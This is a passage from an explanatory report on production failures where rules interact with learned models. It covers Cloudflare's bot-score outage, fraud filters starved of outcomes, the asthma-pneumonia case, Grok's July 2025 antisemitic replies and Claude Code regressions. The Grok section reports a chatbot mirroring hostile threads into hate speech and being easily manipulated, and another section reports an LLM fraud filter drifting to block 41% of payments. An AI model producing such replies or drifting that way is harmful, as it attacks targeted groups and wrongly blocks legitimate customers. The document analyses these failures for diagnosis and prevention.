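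The experience of Hookdeck, a Cloudflare customer, fits this account. Hookdeck receives webhooks, automated messages that one program sends to another, on behalf of other businesses. In *Cloudflare Global Network Outage*, it reports losing 30–35% of its normal volume for about three hours, and credits its permissive bot settings with letting most traffic through despite the scoring fault. Hookdeck also mentions connection failures and the alternation of good and bad files, so the loss does not measure the effect of the settings alone.

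At 13:05, while still investigating the cause, Cloudflare's engineers switched Workers KV, a data store, and Access, a login service, to the older proxy, and errors fell in both. Prince later explained that the older proxy had the same fault with milder effects. It gave traffic a meaningless bot score of zero, which did no harm where no rule used the score.

### Customers' rules as undeclared consumers

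The blocking rules were undeclared consumers in a limited sense. The term refers to systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. Cloudflare knew that customers wrote such rules, since it sells the scores for this purpose and runs many of the rules on its own machines. But customers did not have to declare what their rules assumed, for instance that a score is never zero, so a change to the bot software could break rules that the software's developers had never read.

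Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score*, the reference entry for the field that customers use in their rules, gives a range of 1 to 99 and does not mention zero. A customer who read only that entry could reasonably assume that "below 2" and "exactly 1" were the same condition.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find these dependencies because the firewall rules run on its own network. It could have searched the rules for conditions that a score of zero satisfies, or replayed recorded traffic with every score set to zero and counted the blocked requests. Neither check would have covered customers' own software, some of which also uses the scores.

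### Was it an ordinary configuration fault?

Calling the crash a rule–model interaction adds little, because a bad file can also break a program in a system without machine learning. The limit applied to the number of rows, and any file with more than 200 would have stopped the program, whatever the model had learned from its features. The model mattered only because of how many features it used. With 30 instead of 60, the file might have stayed under the limit.

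The December 5 outage supports this reading. Engineers used an emergency switch to turn off a tool for testing firewall rules, and the older proxy then tried to read a result that did not exist. The error closely resembled the one in November, although no model was involved. Cloudflare later attributed both outages to code written as if its inputs would always be valid.

The false positives, by contrast, came from the combination of customers' blocking rules and the zero scores returned by the older proxy. In the invented example, replacing normal scores with zeros blocks 899 more people under the "below 2" rule but one fewer under the "exactly 1" rule. This difference of 900 is an interaction in the strict sense, because the effect of changing the scores depends on the rule that uses them. Neither part looked broken on its own, since the rule blocked low scores as intended, and the older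 proxy kept serving traffic and returned a value defined in the documentation.

Still, the blocking rules acted on zeros that had replaced the model's estimates. A hand-written scoring program that failed in the same way would have caused the same blocks. The case is therefore good evidence that rules can depend on a model's output format and failure values, but it is not evidence about the effects of learned behaviour.

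### The remedies

Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches to turn off features across the network, and review how each part of the proxy fails. After the December outage, the company also planned "fail-open" error handling, under which the system would return to a known good state or "pass traffic without scoring" if a configuration file is corrupt or exceeds a limit.

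That second option would have kept the newer proxy running, but the older proxy did the same thing on November 18. It passed traffic without scoring it, and the customers' rules then blocked that traffic. Failing open in one component does not keep a site reachable if the next component blocks traffic because a value is missing. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published on December 19, comes closer to a solution. It proposes letting traffic pass "with a passable classification", which presumably means a score that ordinary rules accept, though Cloudflare does not specify one. With such a score, a site under attack by bots would admit them all.

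Code Orange also introduced gradual rollouts for configuration changes, which had previously reached the whole network within seconds. The new process applies a change to a small share of traffic first and automatically reverses it if monitoring shows a problem. This would have caught the crash early. The older proxy's zero scores produced no errors, so the process would catch them only if it monitored the distribution of scores or the share of visitors blocked.

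In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. If its software can't read a new file for the bot model, it now keeps using the old one, and fails open only if no old file is available. Keeping the old file avoids both effects, because the model continues to produce real scores from slightly outdated features. Cloudflare did not say which score customers' rules would receive if the system failed open.

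### Later bot-management incidents

Several later faults affected bot detection without stopping traffic. On December 3, 2025, Cloudflare warned that customers might see more blocked traffic because of "an incorrect Bot Score of 1", according to *Bot Management Issues* (2025), a copy of the notice on the status-tracking site IsDown. Cloudflare reported a fix six minutes later. A rule that blocks only scores of exactly 1 would have ignored the zeros in November but blocked people this time. Cloudflare gave no cause in the notice, but the wrong scores probably did not come from the main learned model, which rarely produces a 1.

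Cloudflare's status page records a longer incident. *Bot Management Issues* (2026), whose entries run from May 5 to May 18, reports that two bot detections were matching traffic unexpectedly. Cloudflare first dated the problem to April 1, then found that it had begun earlier. It disabled the detections everywhere and restored them in stages. The false matches went on for more than a month before Cloudflare announced them, whereas an automated test had detected the November crash within three minutes of the first errors. Cloudflare did not disclose whether the two detections were learned or hand-written, or how many visitors they affected.

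Copies of two more notices survive on tracking sites. Pingoru's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) records a May 15 warning that Cloudflare might classify a higher percentage of traffic as automated. IsDown's *Bot Management* (2026) records that in early June Cloudflare investigated reports of legitimate requests receiving low scores, which meant customers' rules might act against real visitors. Pingoru's *Bot Management* (2026) has "high" instead of "low" in its copy of the June notice, but only low scores would make typical rules block people.

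The June fault also reached customers of Cloudflare's customers. About an hour after Cloudflare's notice, the web-hosting company Kinsta warned that the wrong scores might cause its own Bot Protection feature to block some requests, according to Pingoru's copy of the warning. A shop hosted by Kinsta could lose visitors because of another company's bot scores, even if the shop had written no rule that used them.

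None of these notices identifies a retrained model as the cause. Retraining could produce similar effects, though, and Cloudflare advises customers to review their score-based rules periodically because scores can shift as the model learns. Its earlier models came out as fixed versions, months or years apart, so customers could recheck their thresholds at each release. The current model retrains more often, so customers have to keep monitoring how many people their rules block.

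## Fraud and spam filters that select their model's training data

Cloudflare's customers turned people away while the bot scores were wrong. A blocking rule can also act more slowly, by determining what the next version of a model learns from. When a company blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. The next model's training data then lack the payments that the current model scored as most suspicious.

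### How blocking removes outcomes

A fraud model learns from payments whose outcome is known. The outcome usually comes from cardholders, who notice a charge they did not make and dispute it, sometimes two months later. A blocked payment produces no charge, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes the consequences of filtering at Stripe, which handles online payments for other businesses. Stripe blocks payments that its learned model scores above a chosen threshold, such as 50. Businesses can add their own rules, such as blocking any payment over $100.

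The talk's example starts at the end of 2013. Stripe trains a model on payments from January to September, checks it on October's payments and starts using it to block payments. A year later it repeats the process on payments from 2014, with the same features and algorithm and as much data. The new model does much worse in both validation and production. The main cause was that the first model had been blocking payments throughout 2014. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat said this did not explain such a dramatic drop. He did not give figures for the drop.

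Suppose most payments sent through an anonymising proxy are fraudulent, and a filter blocks all of them except those from long-standing customers. The next model is trained only on the proxy payments that the filter allowed, nearly all of them legitimate, and learns that using a proxy is harmless. This does little harm if the new model runs behind the old filter, which still blocks the other proxy payments. If the new model replaces the filter, it lets the fraudulent payments through.

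The new model's quality therefore depends on which filter stays in front of it. An ordinary test cannot measure this dependence because the test payments have also passed through the old filter. Stripe's validation results fell, probably because the remaining frauds were the hardest to spot, but those results could not measure how the model would handle the payments Stripe had blocked.

### Direct and hidden feedback loops

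In a direct feedback loop, as Sculley and colleagues define it, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. A fraud filter does this when it retrains on the payments it allowed. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving either one changes what visitors click, and therefore the data the other learns from. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may if models update infrequently.

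Shops' rules and fraud models could also form a hidden feedback loop in payments. A shop that blocks every payment over $100 prevents Stripe's model from learning from the outcomes of those payments. If many shops did this, the model might get worse at judging large payments, which would give the shops more reason to keep their rules.

Sculley and colleagues consider bandit algorithms the theoretically correct solution to direct loops. These algorithms try uncertain options to learn about them, but they do not always scale to problems with many possible actions. The paper also suggests adding some randomness to decisions or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. Randomness is easy to add to a payment filter because it has only two main actions, allow and block.

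### Letting a random share through

In this invented example, a filter blocks 1,000 of 10,000 payments, and 700 of the blocked payments are fraudulent. Another 100 frauds are among the 9,000 payments it allows. The company now gives each payment it would have blocked a 5% chance of going through. About 50 go through, of which 35 turn out to be fraudulent and 15 good. Each of these represents 20 payments, so the company gives it a weight of 20, which recovers the 700 frauds and 300 good payments.

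| Data available for training | Frauds | Good payments | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, if every outcome were known | 800 | 9,200 | 8.0% |
| Allowed payments only | 100 | 8,900 | 1.1% |
| With the 5% sample, unweighted | 135 | 8,915 | 1.5% |
| With the 5% sample, weighted | 800 | 9,200 | 8.0% |

The company also needs the sample to measure the filter's precision and recall. Precision, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, is 700 / 1,000, or 70%. Recall, the share of all frauds that the filter blocks, is 700 / 800, or 87.5%.

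Inverse-probability weighting gives a payment that has probability p of going through a weight of 1/p if it does and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is p × 1/p = 1. The method fails when p is zero, because no weight can recover the outcomes of payments that a rule always blocks.

The estimate also varies by chance. In the example, the number of frauds let through would typically differ from 35 by about 6, so the estimate of 700 would be off by about 115. With 100 times as many payments, the typical error would be under 2%.

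Letting through a uniform 5% of the payments the model would block is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one that scores 51 could well be good. Manapat recommended letting payments through with a probability that falls as the score rises, down to perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at the top. This gathers more information where the model is least certain and lets fewer obvious frauds through. But a payment let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tracked its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped when a single payment like this entered or left the window.

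A company can use the same weighted records to evaluate any number of models and thresholds. For example, it could test all four combinations of the old and new models with the old and new thresholds before deploying either change.

The method assumes that payments are independent, which Manapat said was probably untrue. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten more times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being let through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Manapat solved this by deciding once for a whole payment session, so that all its attempts go through or none do.

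### The cost of the sample

In the example, the company knowingly lets 35 frauds through. At $100 each, they would cost $3,500. Shops normally bear this loss, because the card processor takes disputed payments back from them. The company also avoids refusing 15 good customers. If we ignore that benefit and assume all frauds cost the same, the sample pays for itself once the better data raise recall by about 4.4 percentage points (35 of 800 frauds). Manapat suggested setting a budget for the cost, such as $10,000 a month of fraud let through deliberately.

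This is reasonable when each loss is small and the company can refund it. It is unacceptable when a single case can do serious or irreversible harm, as with malware sent by email. It may also be illegal, as with payments to people on a sanctions list.

Staff can instead investigate a random sample of decisions, though this takes staff time. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes that a company automate decisions in a score range only after random audits show that the error rate there is below a set limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 audits that find no errors, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company needs more audits if it tests several score ranges.

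Deng simulated such audits on three public datasets. On IEEE-CIS, the system decided 84.4% of cases automatically. Staff reviewed 24.1%, including audits of 8.5% of all cases that the system had already decided. On Elliptic++, a set of blockchain transactions, the system automated 81.3% of cases, but audits of automated decisions alone covered 24.4%. Too many audits use up the labour that automation was meant to save, although automation is delayed if there are too few.

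These results assume that error rates did not change between the audits and the decisions. Deng proves that some assumption about change is unavoidable. Because outcomes arrive late, two situations can look identical today even though the current automated decisions are all correct in one and all wrong in the other.

### Google's advice on spam

Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends a similar approach for spam filters. It warns against learning only from messages that got past the filter and users then marked as spam, because the filter has already selected them. It suggests delivering a random 1% of all traffic unfiltered and training on that instead. A filter that blocked 75% of spam would still block at least 74% with this change. Every message is equally likely to be chosen, so the training examples need no weights.

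The guide calls this approach less viable for filters that block 95% or more, without giving a reason. Simple arithmetic suggests one:

| Spam the filter blocks | Spam reaching users normally | With 1% of traffic held out | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 25.75% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.95% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.99% | 99% |

Held-out spam becomes more noticeable as the filter improves. Google suggests that companies that only want to measure a good filter's performance hold out 0.1% or even 0.001%, since ten thousand examples are enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

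About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, so a random sample of 10,000 payments would contain only about ten frauds. Sampling from blocked payments, where frauds are concentrated, is much more efficient, but the sampled payments must then be weighted.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC (the ranking measure used for fraud scores) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

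Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules from the data. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The models had learned patients' risk of death under the care they received, but deciding whom to send home required knowing their risk if they were sent home. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the difference, because those patients had received the same care. A model that gave asthma patients low risk scores would rank them correctly in the test, but using those scores to make the decision would result in asthma patients being sent home.

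The "rule" here was a care practice that no one had programmed, and the project never used the neural networks on patients. The researchers knew ways to correct the asthma error in a network, but they could not tell what other similar patterns it contained. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same error, because they could set its asthma weight to zero or a positive number.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for ten pairs of features, so doctors can see how each one affects the predicted risk. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. It learned to predict lower risk for patients with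 asthma, and for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

The 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk. Nobody noticed them at the time because the rule-learning program had not found them. This supports the decision not to use the network, since correcting the asthma pattern alone would have left other errors.

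An expert can delete or redraw the asthma curve, but this fixes only the patterns that someone recognises as wrong, and the data do not show how high the corrected curve should be. Sending some asthma patients home at random would be the equivalent of letting 5% of blocked payments through. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care in this way is usually unethical.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

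Once a hospital uses a model, the model's alerts can affect outcomes, as the intensive care did. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff give the patient fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

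*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* analyses this effect in terms of how much an alert raises the chance of treatment and how often treatment prevents the event. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and nobody would treat them without an alert. If alerts lead to treatment in 80% of cases and treatment prevents half of the events, 40 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 24 events occur. A model retrained on these records learns a risk of 24%. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is 30%, the alerts stop and the number of events rises back to 40 per 100 similar patients. With a threshold of 20%, the alerts would continue.

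### Learning from blocked payments without allowing them

Recent research tries to train models on blocked payments without letting any through. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud-blocking agent trained at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes. An earlier model and rules had blocked those payments, but the paper does not report how many each blocked.

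During training, the agent's reward for approving a payment depended on the real outcome. The researchers had a language model write and revise code to estimate the right reward for blocked payments. The winning code relied on the newest fraud model's score, rewarding the agent for blocking payments that scored above a threshold and for allowing those that scored below it. The threshold ranged from 0.45 to 0.80, depending on the type of buyer.

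The team used payments from April to July 2026 to compare this agent with one trained only on approved payments and with eBay's existing production score. The table shows each system's precision by value, which is the fraudulent share of the money it would block.

| Fraud caught, by value | Production score | Agent trained on approved payments | Agent trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
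| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

Adding the blocked payments to the training data raised precision by 2.4 to 4.7 points over the whole period. Within single months, however, the agent trained with them did better than the other agent in only seven of twelve comparisons. The test required known outcomes, so it presumably covered only payments eBay had approved. If so, it could not show how many blocked payments were legitimate.

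The estimated rewards add no information about what would have happened to a blocked payment. Qu and colleagues warn against treating them as real outcomes. They also note that the method can carry over the old system's bias if that system blocked payments for reasons the newest models cannot detect. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of models that learn from earlier models' outputs, found that retraining can both make a model more useful and amplify its biases. Even a small random sample of blocked payments would give eBay a direct check on its estimates.

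Past decisions can also be mistaken for outcomes. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse company data, GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among 308 couriers whom a risk engine had warned but never deactivated. It labelled couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them earlier or staff had confirmed a theft, and its models reached an AUROC of 0.932 against these labels. That score largely measures agreement with the old engine. The prompt had recommended the labels, so the result is not evidence of poor judgement by Astra, which described them as proxies in its notes.

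*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that writes new blocking rules from its own errors, which makes the missing outcomes a recurring problem. A language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Each week a second language model analyzes errors and proposes rules that would block some payments rated 3 or release some rated 4. An ordinary program accepts a rule only if past outcomes support it.

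Wrongly blocked payments do not come to light the way missed frauds eventually do, so once a new rule starts blocking payments, it removes the evidence needed to recheck it. Tan and colleagues therefore use allowed payments rated 3 as stand-ins for blocked payments rated 4. They remove an old rule only if the later evidence against it is strong and it also fails its original test.

Tan and colleagues replayed a sample of 16,140 transactions, including 813 frauds, from nine weeks of production data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the rating model, the rules raised recall by 7.3 points and precision by 5.4, while the share of payments blocked hardly changed. Recall by value rose by 19.3 points. They consider this larger gain consistent with the imbalance in the evidence, since missed frauds provide direct labels and wrongful blocks do not.

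In another test, the language model kept free-text notes on past outcomes, with no program to check them. The share of payments that GPT-5.4 blocked rose from 8.6% to 41.4%, which the paper attributes to overly broad patterns in the notes. In live use, a filter that drifted this far would also stop receiving the outcomes that could correct it.

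## Grok, July 2025: old instructions added back to a tested model

A language-model product can change its behavior without being retrained if the model receives different instructions. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI said that the language model had not changed and blamed a code update that had added old instructions to the bot's input. The update was live for 16 hours, and the offensive posts appeared during part of that time.

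xAI gave its account in a thread on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the thread, and *Groks instructies* reproduces almost all of it.

| Date (Pacific time for exact hours) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces a significant improvement to Grok |
| July 6 | xAI adds a line to the public system prompt that permits "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
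| July 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update adds the old instructions |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices offensive replies and starts to investigate |
| July 8, 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| July 8, evening | The public prompt no longer contains the July 6 line |
| July 9 | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 12 | xAI publishes its account |

The bot therefore kept running for at least three hours after xAI had noticed the problem.

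### The old instructions and the bot's input

According to xAI, the update changed "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model writes its reply. The change unexpectedly appended a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that a company has stopped using. xAI listed eleven. Several were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and admitting to guesses. The company held three responsible for the offensive replies:

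- Tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- Understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the response.
- Reply just like a human and keep it engaging, without repeating what the post already says.

xAI did not explain why the code still contained these lines or what made the update activate them.

Users call the bot by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, analyzes 41,735 such exchanges from later in 2025. A request may start a conversation or come deep in a thread of other people's posts, so a user can bring the bot into an argument that strangers started.

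Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the prompts that xAI published in May 2025, which show how software turned a request into input for the model. A template described the task, then provided one slot for the user's query and another for an earlier step's analysis of the post. Standing instructions followed, including a 750-character limit. Only headings separated xAI's instructions from the material about users' posts.

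The July template may have been different, and xAI did not say where the old lines were added. It did say that they affected how the bot interpreted posts, so they may have been added at the analysis step. The instructions and the code that appended them were hand-written, and the language model was learned. The analysis probably came from a language model too, but the template does not identify its source.

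The May prompts support xAI's claim that the instructions were old. One of the eleven lines, about being sceptical of mainstream authority, appears word for word in the May prompt for the bot. Another appears in the May prompt for a button that explains posts. But none of the three blamed lines appears in either prompt.

### Why an instruction to mirror depends on the posts

"Be polite" sets the same tone for every reply, but "Reflect the tone of the post" lets the person who wrote the post set the tone. The second instruction calls for a friendly answer to a friendly question about football and a sneering answer to a sneering post.

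Copying a tone without copying opinions is also difficult. Language models learn from human writing, in which contempt for a group usually comes with claims about that group, so a reply that matches the contempt tends to contain similar claims. The line about giving offence removes one reason to leave such claims out. The line about being engaging discourages refusals, which are rarely engaging. Once the bot posts a hostile reply, it becomes part of the thread, and the bot may mirror it in its next reply there. xAI reported an effect of this kind, in which the bot reinforced leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread.

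In an invented example, the bot gives an offensive reply in 1% of hostile threads without the mirroring line and in 30% with it. It never gives one in other threads.

| Offensive replies per 10,000 | Ordinary day, 0.1% of threads hostile | Day with many provocateurs, 5% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mirroring line | 0.1 | 5 |
| With the mirroring line | 3 | 150 |

The same line adds about 3 offensive replies on the ordinary day and 145 on the day with provocateurs. A test on 1,000 ordinary threads would probably produce no offensive replies. Mei and colleagues report that users called Grok about a million times a day in late August 2025, and that it answered about 62% of requests over the following months. At 600,000 replies a day, the rates in the bottom row would produce 180 offensive replies on the ordinary day and 9,000 on the day with provocateurs.

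The mix of posts changed on July 8. xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage", so people were apparently coming to provoke it.

Mirroring does not fully explain the best-known exchange. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces it to a troll account that had mocked children killed in a flood. Grok attacked the account's owner and made an antisemitic remark about the surname. It may have picked up the post's hostile tone, but it opposed the troll, so the antisemitism did not come from agreeing with that post. It could have come from other posts in the conversation or from the model's training. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references that users had not asked for.

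### Tests of a system that had since changed

xAI described two stages of testing. It first evaluates a new model on its own for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". Then it connects the model to the bot and tests the two together, including the bot's system prompt and tools, against the range of people who use X. The second stage is a system test, so xAI did not rely on component tests alone.

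But xAI described this procedure for new models, and the July 7 change was to code. The company did not say whether it repeated the second stage after that change. It had most likely tested a different combination of model and instructions from the one running on July 8. Jewish Insider reported that Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, later told members of Congress that the company carries out extensive evaluations before any update. If those evaluations covered the July 7 update, they detected neither the extra instructions nor their effect. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests before the May 14 and July 4 updates had given any warning. xAI's thread contains no test results.

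A much simpler check could have caught the mistake. Before a release, a program can assemble the full input for a few sample posts and compare its fixed parts with an approved version. This comparison would have revealed the eleven extra lines without anyone having to judge whether they were dangerous.

xAI had already tightened its controls after an earlier incident. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up a false claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company then promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review, and, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, that a team would monitor the bot around the clock. A review of prompt edits offers little protection when the instructions arrive through a code change, as they did in July.

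### What the ablations can show

xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines. It published the three lines but did not report how many threads it tried or how often removing each line stopped the offensive replies.

Those details matter because the instructions may have interacted with one another. If the bot misbehaved only when all three lines were present, removing any one would have stopped the misbehavior and made that line look like the sole cause. If either of two lines was enough to cause it, removing just one of them would have changed nothing. Even testing every combination of prompt lines would not show how much the model contributed, because the model stays the same throughout.

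### Competing explanations

Many early reports connected the outburst with the line that xAI had added to the public prompt on July 6. That line could change answers. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. But the survey questions contained no hostile thread for Grok to mirror, so the test is weak evidence about its behaviour on July 8.

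The timing favours xAI's explanation. The worst posts appeared within hours after the code update, when the public line had already been in place for more than a day. But both sets of instructions were active for most or all of the 16 hours, so the combination may have caused the posts.

| | Old instructions absent | Old instructions present |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 line absent | Before July 6: no comparable outburst | Not observed in public |
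| July 6 line present | July 6 and 7: answers moved to the right | July 7 and 8: the outburst |

xAI could have filled the empty cell by running the old instructions without the July 6 line. If its ablations included this combination, it did not report the result.

At least one antisemitic reply came too early for the code update to have caused it. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a reply about Hollywood that was already in the news on July 6. In June, Grok had called similar claims antisemitic, according to eWeek. The cause may have been the new public line or whatever Musk had announced on July 4. Chatbot answers also vary between requests, so a single reply is weak evidence of a lasting change.

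On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and the next day that xAI was fixing "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. Both remarks fit xAI's account, since an instruction to mirror users makes a bot easier to manipulate. On July 12, the day of xAI's thread, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the trained model underlying Grok. *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025) gives the dates of the last two remarks. The fuller text at Maginative shows that Musk was describing how hard it was to avoid both a left-leaning bot and one like that of July 8, so his July 12 remark concerns the model's general tendencies more than the cause of the July 8 posts.

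Still, it is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Members of Congress had raised the same issue, asking why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and model weights. Lim answered in August that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that the fault was in the bot's "integration layer" on X.

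Because the model had not changed, it cannot explain why the behaviour began on July 8, but it can help explain why the instructions had such an effect. Given the same eleven lines, another model might have produced only rude replies. Testing this would require running the same instructions and threads on several models, and xAI has published no such comparison.

Outsiders also cannot verify that the model stayed the same. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested at the time that xAI had quietly begun using a new model, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, an Associated Press story republished by Value the Markets. Lim's letter contradicts this, but xAI had an interest in presenting the episode as a coding error. The code update is still the most likely reason for the sudden onset, but we don't know how much the July 6 line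 and the model's training contributed.

### The fix and the published prompts

xAI deleted the old instructions and restructured the system. It then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies and confirmed that the problem had gone. This is a good test of the repair, though it covers only provocations that people had already tried. The company also said that it had added monitoring and new checks before releases.

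Some of the new public instructions worked against mirroring. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that they allowed Grok to ignore users who demanded a partisan answer, and required it to treat opinions from X users as biased. They still permitted politically incorrect claims, but now required "empirical evidence" for them. The New York Times reported that an earlier prompt with this permission returned on July 15. No outburst on the scale of July 8 seems to have followed, which suggests that the permission was not enough by itself to cause one. The comparison is imperfect, because xAI had also changed the model and other instructions by then.

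xAI promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where it had posted its prompts since May. The July incident exposed a weakness in this form of openness. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the blamed line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. Willison, a software developer, recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, because the company was still doing this by hand. Even automatic publication would miss lines that other code adds later, unless xAI published the complete text that the model receives.

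### The nickname returns through web search

Within days of its release, Grok 4 repeated part of the July 8 behaviour for a different reason. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web. It found a widely shared joke about an offensive nickname the bot had used for itself on July 8, and answered with the nickname. On July 15, xAI said it had changed the prompts (Willison, 2025). It had added lines stating that Grok could not trust outside sources about its own identity and should avoid searching for such information. xAI later extended this restriction to cases where the user asks for a search.

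xAI did not attribute this episode to the old instructions, which it had already deleted. The offensive text came from search results instead of a thread, so removing the mirroring line could not prevent it. It also resembles the hidden feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues described, because the earlier bot's posts had changed the web pages that the later model read.

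## Claude Code, April 2026: a length limit that lowered coding scores

xAI added old instructions to Grok by mistake. A company can also write a new instruction on purpose, test it for weeks and still make its product worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released a change to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited the length of the model's replies. Internal tests had shown no problem. Four days later the company removed the limit, because a wider set of evaluations included one on which it had lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on April 23, describes this change and two others that had made Claude Code worse since March.

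### What surrounds the model in a coding agent

A coding agent reads, edits and tests software with little supervision. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and uses the common term "harness" for everything in an agent except the model. The model can only produce text, including requests to use a tool, such as "run this command". The harness carries out each request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the task is finished.

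Claude Code's harness assembles the system prompt from more than a dozen sections, some fixed and some computed for each turn. It also sends descriptions of the tools the model can use. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured this material at 16,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments). The user's own request made up less than 1% of the input.

Context management determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives again at each turn. An effort setting influences how long the model thinks. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

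People write or choose all these parts of the harness, while the model's response to them is learned.

### The three changes

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

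The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them apart from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations and its staff's daily use did not reproduce the problems.

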